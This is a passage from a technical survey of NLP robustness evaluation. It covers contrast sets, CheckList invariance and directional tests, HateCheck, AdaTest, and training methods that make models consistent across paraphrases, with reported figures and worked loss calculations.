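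BERT handled some sentence types well even when their templates were left out of training. But when the only passive premises in the training data were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, it got every example with an entailing passive premise wrong. It had probably learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, much as BiDAF had learned a new shortcut from Jia and Liang's added sentences.

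### Contrast sets

HANS and PAWS each target a shortcut that researchers had already identified. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed a more general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts who know a test set make small edits to some of its items, usually changing the correct answer. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits leave most of the wording in place, so any superficial cue in the original is likely to remain even when the answer changes.

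As with Gan and Ng's main test set, no model should influence the choice of edits. For most collections, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The first two columns show accuracy, except for DROP, where they show F1.

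| Task and model | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP), MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Sentences about pairs of photographs (NLVR2), LXMERT | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Attaching phrases in a parse tree, a neural parser | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

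The consistency figures are not comparable between tasks because some sets contain more edits than others. BoolQ averages almost five edits per original, while IMDb has one.

If BERT's accuracy on the original IMDb reviews in these pairs was about 93.8%, it misclassified 6.2% of them, along with 15.8% of the edited reviews. Those shares add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs with at least one error, so BERT hardly ever got both reviews in a pair wrong. There are only two labels, and the reviews in a pair have opposite correct ones. When BERT got just one review wrong, it had therefore given both the same label, which means that nearly all its failures were cases of overstability.

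The parser had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes how they demanded them. The low consistency suggests that the parser mostly based its choice on the words before the phrase and seldom changed it when the rest of the phrase changed.

The models' drops in accuracy don't seem to come from the edited items being harder. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the collections, and none of them answered questions they had written. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on questions about who or what a passage refers to, where the model's accuracy fell by 15.1 points.

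As with invariance tests, passing a contrast set proves less than failing one, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power".

### Paraphrases with few shared words

Models that rely on word overlap make the opposite mistake when two sentences mean the same but share few words. PAWS rarely tests for this because even its paraphrases stay close to their originals. Jayawardena and Yapa broke the parse trees of paired sentences into all their parts and measured the share of parts found in only one of the two trees. That share was 47% for PAWS paraphrases from Wikipedia and 70% for Quora paraphrases.

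Training on PAWS alone is also risky. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, trained a multilingual relative of RoBERTa on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. Its error rate was only 15.2% on PAWS-X, a test set made by translating PAWS pairs into six other languages. But given sentence pairs that people had rated 3 out of 5 or lower for similarity, it labeled 46.6% of them as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on PAWS mixed with ordinary Quora pairs, which probably explains why those models did not get worse on Quora.

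Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, reversed the PAWS design. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite a sentence so that it kept its meaning but looked as different as possible. Two sentences counted as equivalent if an entailment model found that each implied the other. BLEURT, a neural similarity measure that usually ranges from about −2.2 to 1.1, checked how different they looked. The payment in dollars was

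m / (1 + e^(5b))²,

where m is 1 if the sentences imply each other and 0 if they don't, and b is the BLEURT score. An equivalent sentence earned about 99 cents at b = −1, 25 cents at b = 0 and less than a cent at b = 0.5. Anything above 0.5 earned nothing.

The workers made 5,007 attempts, and 53.1% met both conditions. They found at least one acceptable rewrite for 75% of the 1,631 source sentences.

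Nighojkar and Licato tested a RoBERTa model trained on pairs of tweets. They scored it by Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The model scored 0.358 on an older collection of sentence pairs from the news, but only 0.222 on the workers' sentences. Training it on some of the workers' sentences raised its score on the rest from 0.218 to 0.440, and adding machine-written examples to the training data raised it to 0.525.

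These scores depend on labels from the entailment model, some of which are wrong. It labeled "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!", but labeled a rewrite whose main change was to add "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale" as not equivalent. Entailment models had also failed badly on HANS, although this one was trained on more varied data. Since the same model labeled both the training and the test pairs, some of the improvement may come from reproducing its mistakes.

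## 2020: Invariance tests in behavioral checklists

By 2020, researchers had separate tests for synonyms, reworded questions, swapped words and misleading sentences, but most covered a single task. Ribeiro and colleagues brought them together in CheckList, a method and software package for testing models by their behavior alone. Their work won the best overall paper award at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

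CheckList addresses the problem that a single accuracy figure can hide a basic weakness. In a standard validation set of film-review sentences, BERT correctly classified 91.5% of those with a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of simple test sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

### A grid of capabilities and test types

CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with linguistic capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. The ten capabilities are vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, named entities, fairness, order of events, negation, coreference (which person "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Users can add other capabilities.

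- A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple examples with known labels. The model has to give the right label.
- An invariance test (INV) changes an input in a way that should not affect the label. The model has to keep its prediction.
- A directional expectation test (DIR) changes an input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

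The grid prompts a tester to consider each capability with each type of test, although some cells stay empty.

Three tools help testers create test cases. A template such as "I NEGATION VERB the THING" produces a sentence for every combination of words in its slots, including "I didn't love the food." Word lists supply names, cities, nationalities and religions, and RoBERTa can suggest more words for a slot. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorts by sentiment. Perturbation functions edit existing texts, for instance by adding typos or changing names.

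### One invariance test from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether place names affect a sentiment model.

1. The tester picks the cell for named entities and invariance. The expectation is that replacing one place with another leaves the sentiment unchanged.
2. The tester collects real tweets to airlines, which need no labels.
3. A perturbation function looks for a place name in each tweet and makes copies with other places. One tweet asks JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba, and a copy asks for Canada.
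4. The model classifies the original and every copy.
5. The software compares the predictions and reports the share of cases that failed.

In the code examples in *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the function that replaces words returns nothing for a text that lacks the word to replace, so the test excludes that text. The failure rate therefore covers only the texts that the function changes, unlike the published rates for SEARs, the search-and-replace rules of 2018.

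A test counts as a failure only if the predicted label changes and the model's probability moves by more than 0.1, so tiny shifts across a label boundary don't count. BERT and RoBERTa had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", so Ribeiro and colleagues treated a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. An original tweet with a probability of 0.70 therefore counts as positive.

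| Probability for the copy | Label | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | positive | 0.25 | pass |
| 0.64 | neutral | 0.06 | pass |
| 0.55 | neutral | 0.15 | fail |

A case can also have several copies. In the formal definition that Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, give for these tests, the model passes only if

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ),

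where x₀ is the original and x₁ to xₙ are the copies. They leave out the 0.1 margin. Under this rule a single changed label fails the whole case, so the failure rate is a worst-case figure.

### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

CheckList's invariance tests require an edit to preserve the label, O(x′) = O(x), but not the meaning, SemEq(x, x′) = 1. Switching Cuba to Canada, for example, changes the tweet's meaning but keeps its label.

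Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions of a duplicate Quora pair changes their meaning, but they should remain duplicates. If the name changes in only one question, they should no longer be duplicates, so that edit belongs in a directional test. In question answering, a new place name in the passage could change the correct answer.

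The wider standard lets testers use many edits that a paraphrase test would not allow. But if changing a place name changes a model's prediction, the model is reacting to something irrelevant to its task, which is a different fault from reacting to wording. Anyone studying semantic invariance should therefore look at the synonym and paraphrase tests separately.

Ribeiro and colleagues do not report what share of their edits preserve the correct label, and nobody else has published a count of those that do not. Swapping one city for another is unlikely to change a tweet's sentiment, but replacing "neutral" words is less certain to preserve it. That test changes "the nightmare continues" to "our nightmare continues" and "concerned that I'm about to fly" to "concerned when I'm about to fly", both of which seem harmless.

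### Tweets about airlines

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The percentages are out of all cases, including those where the model's first prediction was wrong.

| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch place names | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Switch people's names | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
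| Replace neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Add random web links or user names | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Swap two neighboring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The released sentiment tests appear to contain up to 500 cases each. At that size, Google's 20.8% on place names is consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 24%, so its gap with Microsoft is far too large to be chance, though the gap between Microsoft and BERT could be.

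None of these edits was designed to mislead a particular model. Surprisingly, RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, matched or outperformed the commercial services on four of the five tests, even though social media is among the listed uses of those services.

The other columns show whether a model got its low rate by ignoring the text. When the testers added a negative phrase to a tweet, Google's predicted sentiment became more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Its service therefore misread negative phrases as well as reacting to place names, which should not affect sentiment. However, a directional test of this kind can't detect a model that never changes its output, because such a model never moves in the wrong direction, so detecting one requires tests with labels.

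### Three ways to test a paraphrase

BERT and RoBERTa had 91.1% and 91.3% accuracy on the Quora benchmark, above the human score. The paraphrase tests for these models include all three test types, and their failure rates are very different.

| Type | Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV | Replace a word with a synonym in a real pair; the prediction should stay the same | 13.1% | 12.7% |
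| DIR | Pair a question with its own paraphrase; the prediction should be "duplicate" | 69.0% | 25.0% |
| MFT | Pair two template questions that differ by a synonym; "duplicate" | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| MFT | Pair an active question with its passive form; "duplicate" | 65.8% | 98.6% |

The first test measures how often an edit changes the model's answer. One edit changes "organized religion" to "organised religion" in one question of a pair, and a model that was wrong about the pair beforehand passes if it stays wrong. The second test measures how often the model's answer is wrong, regardless of its earlier prediction. It pairs "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" with "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?" Because the measures differ, BERT's failure rates of 13.1% on the first test and 69.0% on the second don't show that added phrases are five times as harmful as synonyms.

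RoBERTa's results on passives suggest that it relied on the order of the names as a shortcut. It rejected nearly all pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same but reverse the names. In a companion test, it accepted every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which keep the names in order but differ in meaning. A model that checked only the order of the names would give almost exactly these answers. It would also reject "Is Nicole related to Heather?" paired with "Is Heather related to Nicole?", and RoBERTa rejected all such pairs.

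One published figure seems to contradict this explanation, possibly because of a labeling error. RoBERTa has a 100% failure rate on pairs such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which a model that relied on name order would correctly reject. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released cases for this test were labeled "duplicate", apparently by mistake. If the published rate used those labels, RoBERTa correctly rejected every pair.

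Both models also relied too much on names in other ways. When a name changed in only one of the two questions, BERT wrongly labeled the pair as duplicates in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. Swapping the order of the two questions changed 4.4% of BERT's predictions and 2.2% of RoBERTa's.

### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team had already evaluated the service on public benchmarks, written its own tests for negation and emojis, and fixed problems that customers complained about. In a session of about five hours, the team devised roughly 30 tests without having seen the existing ones. About half were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about evenly between invariance and directional tests. The team ran about 20 of them with the researchers' help.

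The team found many bugs it had not known about and tested things the researchers had not thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these bugs five hours of ordinary testing would have found.

The second study gave 18 people with NLP experience two hours, including instructions, to test BERT on Quora questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template tools. Participants rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the bug was worth fixing.

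| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one serious bug per person, a difference well within the variation between participants. When someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again, the overall result was nearly the same. Participants wrote only MFTs to save time, so the experiment did not test whether CheckList helps people write better invariance tests.

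### Artificial sentences and arbitrary choices

CheckList's invariance and directional tests mostly edit real text, so the objection that template sentences are unnatural applies mainly to its minimum functionality tests (MFTs). The MFTs are deliberately simple, since a model that can't handle "The food is not poor." has a problem regardless of its other abilities. Ribeiro and colleagues meant CheckList to complement benchmarks, not replace them.

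The objection applies more strongly to the percentages. Hundreds of sentences from one template may all fail for the same reason. In a Quora test that contrasts "before becoming" with "after becoming", BERT failed 100% of the cases and RoBERTa failed none. In a similar test about eating before or after 10pm, BERT failed 98.0% and RoBERTa failed 34.4%. Anyone who used only the first template would have concluded that RoBERTa handled the distinction reliably.

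Sameer Singh, who helped create CheckList, later examined this problem by rewording templates from published tests of social bias, in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022). Seven of these templates tested whether a sentiment model gave different scores to sentences that differed only in a person's gender. One rewording changed "The situation makes PERSON feel EMOTION" to "PERSON is feeling EMOTION due to the situation". Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the verdict. Nine removed a significant difference in favor of men, three introduced one, and one reversed its direction.

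The effect was larger in a test where a model fills in a blank. With the template "TARGET is ATTRIBUTE", the model associated 21.7% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the share to 66.5%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered it to 6.1%. A conclusion about gender bias should hold in both tenses, even though changing the tense isn't a strict paraphrase.

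Rewording can also affect something a test isn't meant to measure, such as how often a model refuses to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, asked models to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents. It reports that GPT-6 Luna's ratings stayed close to neutral under reworded instructions, but in one setting its refusals rose from 10% to 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

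I would therefore not read a CheckList failure rate as an estimate of how often users will meet a failure. The rate is more useful to a developer who reruns the same cases on the next version of a model to check whether a known weakness remains.

### Hate speech and human-checked labels

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) adapted the approach to hate speech detectors. They reduced their own influence on what to test by interviewing 21 employees of 16 organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems would remove posts that quote hateful remarks to condemn them, so *HateCheck* tests for this.

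HateCheck has 29 tests, 18 of hateful content and 11 of harmless content that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", a minimal change from "I hate immigrants". Unlike CheckList, HateCheck includes a human check of its test cases. Five trained annotators judged each of 3,901 candidate cases, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label on 99.4%. The team dropped the other 22 cases and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

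The tests are all labeled examples, so they catch both hateful statements that a system misses and harmless ones that it flags. Perspective, a commercial system from Google's sister company Jigsaw, correctly flagged 96.4% of statements that a group's lives do not matter. But it also wrongly flagged nearly all statements that no member of a group deserves to die, getting only 3.8% of them right. SiftNinja, another commercial system, labeled most examples harmless and got 96.2% of the second kind right but only 2.9% of the first.

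*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. It omits the tests for slurs with second meanings and for reclaimed slurs, which often have no direct equivalent in other languages.

### A language model as test writer

A checklist can cover only the cases its writers think of, so Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used the language model GPT-3 to suggest more. In their tool, AdaTest, a person starts with a few tests on a topic. GPT-3 receives about seven of them and writes dozens more, which the tool runs on the target model and sorts by how badly the model does. The person reviews the top few and keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 uses as examples for the next round.

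One participant began this process with "This is not good", which the target model gave zero probability of being positive. After sentences about pizza and escargot, the participant reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated positive with a score of 0.94.

Ten experts tested two models with both AdaTest and CheckList, spending eight minutes on each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. One model was Microsoft's sentiment service. It had failed only 4% of CheckList's cases in a test that included clearly positive statements and 0% in a test of negated positive ones, but the experts found many failures on the same topics. The service correctly classified "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral.

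Invariance tests had similar gaps. A company team used CheckList to check that changing names did not affect its program for finding tasks in emails, but it had not thought to test pronouns. AdaTest revealed that the program could treat "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

AdaTest selects cases that a particular model gets wrong, so its results, like attack success rates, can't be used as failure rates. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), Gao, Ilharco and colleagues use another later version, AdaVision, to search for groups of photographs that a vision model misclassifies.

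### Passing the tests by learning them

A developer who finds failures will want to train the model on them. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) did this with BERT, leaving some tests out of training to see whether the improvement carried over. Accuracy on the omitted tests rose when they left out individual tests, but not when they left out a whole class of related tests, such as all those on negation, and scores on ordinary tweets fell.

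One tweet asked for a scholarship, with a space between every letter. BERT gave "non-hateful" a probability of 98.5% for this tweet before the training and 1.4% afterward. In HateCheck, every text with spaced-out letters is hateful.

Their 2023 study repeated the experiment with CheckList's own tests. The researchers trained BERT first on film reviews, then on either the tests alone or a mixture of tests and reviews. They report the harmonic mean of the pass rate and ordinary accuracy. Solving for the pass rate gives these approximate figures for sentiment.

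| | Reviews only | Then tests | Then mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on film reviews | 91.7% | 82.3% | 90.8% |
| Pass rate, all tests used in training | 60% | 100% | 97% |
| Pass rate, each test held out in turn | | 91% | 89% |
| Pass rate, each capability held out | | 80% | 72% |
| Pass rate, each test type held out | | 55% | 60% |

The perfect score in the second column is misleading, because BERT scored only 80% on capabilities left out of its training, though this was still better than the original 60%. For Quora questions, holding out whole capabilities removed nearly all the gain. Training on the tests alone raised the combined score only from 74.7 to 75.8. Adding ordinary reviews to the training data preserved most of the accuracy on reviews.

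Training on invariance tests carries a particular risk. For these tests the training penalty was

−Σ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of label k for the original and qₖ is its probability for the edited copy. The penalty is zero if the model is certain of the same label both times, whichever label that is. After training on only the invariance and directional tests, BERT called 95% of film reviews negative, although 47% were. On CheckList's template sentences it did the opposite and called almost none negative.

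The directional tests did little to prevent this. The original model's average confidence was 0.97, so a test that a model fails only if confidence rises is almost impossible to fail. In question answering, some models learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a period or nothing at all. They did this on invariance tests and ordinary questions but answered the labeled template questions almost perfectly. For one of the models trained on the tests alone, the share of exact answers on SQuAD fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioral tests with current methods.

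Ribeiro and Lundberg had more success with AdaTest, which tests a model again after each round of training. One CheckList test uses pairs of Quora questions that should count as duplicates because "more" of a quality means "less" of its opposite, as in becoming more patient and becoming less irritable. After training on such pairs, RoBERTa also treated questions about becoming "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. AdaTest exposed this new error, and the next round of training corrected it.

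They compared the two methods on PAWS, the pairs with nearly identical words. Neither method's training examples came from PAWS. Training RoBERTa on examples from CheckList's templates for six topics lowered its accuracy from 44.4% to 32.9%, while training it on AdaTest's examples for the same topics raised its accuracy to 53.8%. If they used the standard Quora-based test set, 53.8% is still well below the roughly 72% a model would get by always answering "no".

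## 2018 to 2021: Training models to give the same answer to paraphrases

When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on CheckList's tests, much of the improvement did not carry over to the tests they had held out. Training a model to ignore wording can fail in the same way, because the model may learn to handle only the rewrites it has seen. From 2018 to 2021, researchers tried three methods: adding paraphrases to the training data, penalizing models for answering a paraphrase differently, and training networks for which a calculation could prove that certain word swaps would not change the answer.

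### Adding paraphrases to the training data

In data augmentation, researchers rewrite training examples, keep the original labels and retrain the model on the larger set. Iyyer and colleagues used sentences restructured by SCPN, and Ribeiro and colleagues used their search-and-replace rules. Gan and Ng added 25,000 machine-generated paraphrases of SQuAD questions to the training data.

| Rewrites and measure | Before | After | Score on ordinary data |
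|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN, sentiment inputs broken | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% to 83.0% |
| SCPN, entailment inputs broken | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% to 82.7% |
| SEARs, errors on altered visual questions | 12.6% | 1.4% | 55.6% to 54.3% |
| SEARs, errors on altered reviews | 12.6% | 3.4% | 77.9% to 78.7% |
| Gan and Ng, BERT's F1 on ordinary rewordings | 87.63 | 88.62 | 91.00 to 90.88 |
| Gan and Ng, BERT's F1 on adversarial rewordings | 63.18 | 73.85 | 91.00 to 90.49 |

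Lower is better in the first four rows and higher in the last two. The SCPN figures are shares of all inputs, while the SEAR figures cover only inputs that the model answered correctly before the rewrite.

The SCPN and SEAR results don't show whether the models could handle kinds of rewrite they weren't trained on. Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates for the training and test paraphrases, and warned that the gain applied only to those templates. Ribeiro and colleagues trained and tested on the same rules, four for visual questions and 16 for sentiment. For the visual model, the new training data added questions beginning with "which" that had been missing. This kind of training is enough for a developer who wants to fix a known bug.

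Training on back-translations worked less reliably. On entailment, it cut the share of inputs that back-translation broke from 20.4% to 11.2%. On film reviews, the share hardly changed, from 20.2% to 20.0%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Iyyer and colleagues suspected that the back-translations varied too little in structure to teach the sentiment model anything.

Gan and Ng's tests were somewhat more demanding, because people had checked or written the questions. On the 1,062 ordinary rewordings, retraining recovered 11 of the 40 exact matches that BERT had lost, 25 of BiDAF's 42, and all 22 of DrQA's. However, the same paraphrase generator had produced both these rewordings and the training questions.

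Gan and Ng trained separate models for the 56 adversarial questions. To imitate how those questions had been written by hand, they had the generator reword training questions with phrases from sentences that contained a tempting wrong answer. BERT's exact matches rose from 32 to 39, compared with 46 on the original questions. BiDAF's rose from 17 to 22 and DrQA's only from 22 to 23. Training on machine-made rewordings evidently helped BERT with human ones, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the test was so small.

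### Penalizing a change of answer

Augmentation treats a sentence and its paraphrase as two separate examples. A consistency loss links them by adding a penalty when the model's outputs differ. *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation* (2020) gives a total of this form, with back-translation supplying the paraphrase x′:

L = L_task(x, y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

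Here y is the correct output, f(x) stands for the model's probabilities instead of its final choice, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ).

Suppose a sentiment model gives a review probabilities of 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative, but gives its paraphrase 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty before weighting is

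0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The model calls both versions positive, so an invariance test would count a pass, but the penalty still pushes the probabilities together. If the paraphrase received 0.4 and 0.6, the prediction would flip and the penalty would be about 0.55.

The penalty doesn't depend on the label y, so researchers can compute it on unlabeled text. It is also zero for a model that gives every input the same probabilities, and only the task loss discourages that solution.

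*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) used a consistency loss to reduce the number of labeled examples a model needs.

1. The model classifies a batch of labeled texts, which gives the ordinary task loss.
2. It classifies a larger batch of unlabeled texts and a back-translation of each through French, which gives the consistency loss.

The program adds the two losses and adjusts the model to reduce their sum. It treats the probabilities for the original text as fixed, so training moves the paraphrase's probabilities toward them. Xie and colleagues wrote the penalty as a cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where p is the distribution for the original text and q is the distribution for the paraphrase. The cross-entropy exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on p, and since p is fixed, the two have the same effect on training.

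With 20 labeled IMDB reviews, the method cut the error of the smaller version of BERT from 18.40% to 5.45%. A larger BERT with extra pretraining on film reviews did best. Its error fell from 6.50% to 4.20%, slightly below the 4.51% of a large BERT trained on all 25,000 labels.

Xie and colleagues explain the gain by imagining a line between every text and each of its possible paraphrases. The lines join texts into groups, and one labeled example can supply the label for its whole group, however many paraphrases away the other members are. If a share Pᵢ of all texts belongs to group i, and there are m labeled examples, the chance that a new text falls in a group without a label is

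Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ.

If 20 labels are assigned at random across 100 equal groups of texts linked by paraphrase, about 82% of the texts (0.99²⁰) are expected to be in a group with no label. With ten groups, the share falls to about 12% (0.9²⁰). More varied paraphrases link more texts together, so there are fewer groups and fewer texts are left without a label.

The argument assumes that no paraphrase changes the correct label. A single back-translation that turned a complaint into praise would connect a group of negative examples to a group of positive ones. Xie and colleagues measured classification errors rather than how often a paraphrase changed the prediction, so their results don't show how much the models' sensitivity to wording fell.

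A later result casts doubt on whether the gains came from paraphrasing. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that replacing random words worked as well as back-translation, or better, on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. Random replacement does nothing to preserve meaning, so much of the benefit probably came from making the model less dependent on any single word. Xie and colleagues did find that back-translation was better for predicting Yelp ratings on a five-star scale, with an error of 41.35% against 43.38% for random replacement. A model trained with neither had an error of 50.80%.

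### Rules for when the answer should change

A consistency loss can also require the answer to change when the question does. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) applied this to questions that compare things or ask about causes. If the sun looks larger from Mercury than from Earth, the answer to a question about which planet it looks smaller from must be Earth. Rules can also chain causes. If a tsunami makes wood wetter, and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

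A program used such rules, with a short list of antonyms written by experts, to create new training questions and their answers. For a question q with answer a and its opposite q* with answer a*, the penalty was

|ln p(a | q) − ln p(a* | q*)|.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the two correct answers, the penalty is ln 3, or about 1.1. If both probabilities are 0.1, the penalty is zero, even though the model is probably getting both answers wrong. Asai and Hajishirzi therefore trained the model on the task alone before adding the penalty.

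The violations in the table are the share of cases in which the model's answers broke the rules.

| Questions | Measure | RoBERTa | With new questions | With new questions and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (WIQA) | Accuracy | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| | Violations | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Comparing quantities (QuaRel) | Accuracy | 80.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| | Violations | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
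| Comparing entities (HotpotQA) | F1 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| | Violations | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

The new questions account for most of the improvement. On HotpotQA, both figures were slightly worse with the penalty added than with the new questions alone. The original model's 65.2% on that dataset reflects severe overstability. For example, when asked which of two filmmakers had the wider range of professions and which had the narrower, it named the same one both times. As with SEARs, the training questions came from the same kinds of rule that define a violation, so the drop to 6.3% may not extend to opposites that the rules don't cover.

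### Generating a question from its answer

Shah and colleagues developed cycle-consistent training, which uses an answering model F and a question generator G that writes new questions during training.

1. F receives an image and a question Q, and gives an answer A′.
2. G receives the image and F's probabilities for the possible answers, and writes a question Q′.
3. F answers Q′, giving A″.

If Q′ is a good rewording of Q, the two answers should agree. With A as the correct answer, the total loss is

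L_F(A, A′) + λ_G L_G(Q, Q′) + λ_C L_cycle(A, A″).

The first term of the loss penalizes a wrong answer to the original question, the second penalizes a generated question that differs from the original, and the third penalizes a wrong answer to the generated question. The third term compares the model's answer to the generated question (A″) with the correct answer, not with the model's answer to the original question (A′), so the method is closer to data augmentation than to a consistency loss based on KL divergence.

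An answer such as "yes" fits many questions, so G also receives information about which regions of the image F used to answer the original question. The team left out the third term for the first 5,500 training steps, because the untrained networks could otherwise settle on useless questions that F could easily answer.

Many generated questions were still bad, so training used only those that F answered correctly or whose representation had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to that of the original. Without this filter, accuracy on the standard VQA test fell from 69.64% to 66.31% for BAN and from 66.25% to 62.18% for BUTD. With the filter, it rose to 69.87% for BAN and 67.55% for BUTD. Unfiltered training had evidently taught the models to give the original question's answer to generated questions that had a different answer.

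CS(4), the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all four wordings, rose for each model.

| Model | CS(4) before | CS(4) after | Accuracy on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 34.47% | 42.55% | 51.22% to 52.58% |
| Pythia | 39.49% | 44.30% | 54.20% to 55.65% |
| BAN | 39.87% | 48.18% | 55.87% to 56.59% |

These gains are better evidence than the SCPN and SEAR results because Shah and colleagues trained the models on machine-written questions and tested them on human-written rewordings kept out of training.

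BAN's accuracy on rewordings rose by less than a point while its CS(4) rose by more than eight, so its errors must have become concentrated in fewer questions. Kant and colleagues report that BAN's CS(3) rose from 47.45 to 51.76 after the training. Together with CS(4), these scores imply that the share of questions with exactly three wordings right fell from about 30% to 14%, while the share with two or fewer right rose from about 30% to 37%. If the published scores are accurate, the training made BAN more consistent partly by making it wrong more often on questions it already found difficult. For Pythia, by contrast, the share with two or fewer right fell from about 35% to 29%.

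### Pulling paraphrases together

Kant and colleagues trained a model to represent a question and its paraphrase by similar vectors, and questions with different answers by dissimilar ones. This is called contrastive training. In its basic form, the loss for a question i and its paraphrase p is

−ln [exp(s(i, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ)],

where s is cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the other questions k in the batch, including p. Suppose τ is 0.5, the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9, and two questions with other answers have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is then about 0.50. If the similarity of 0.5 rises to 0.9, the loss rises to about 0.79, although the paraphrase is as close as before.

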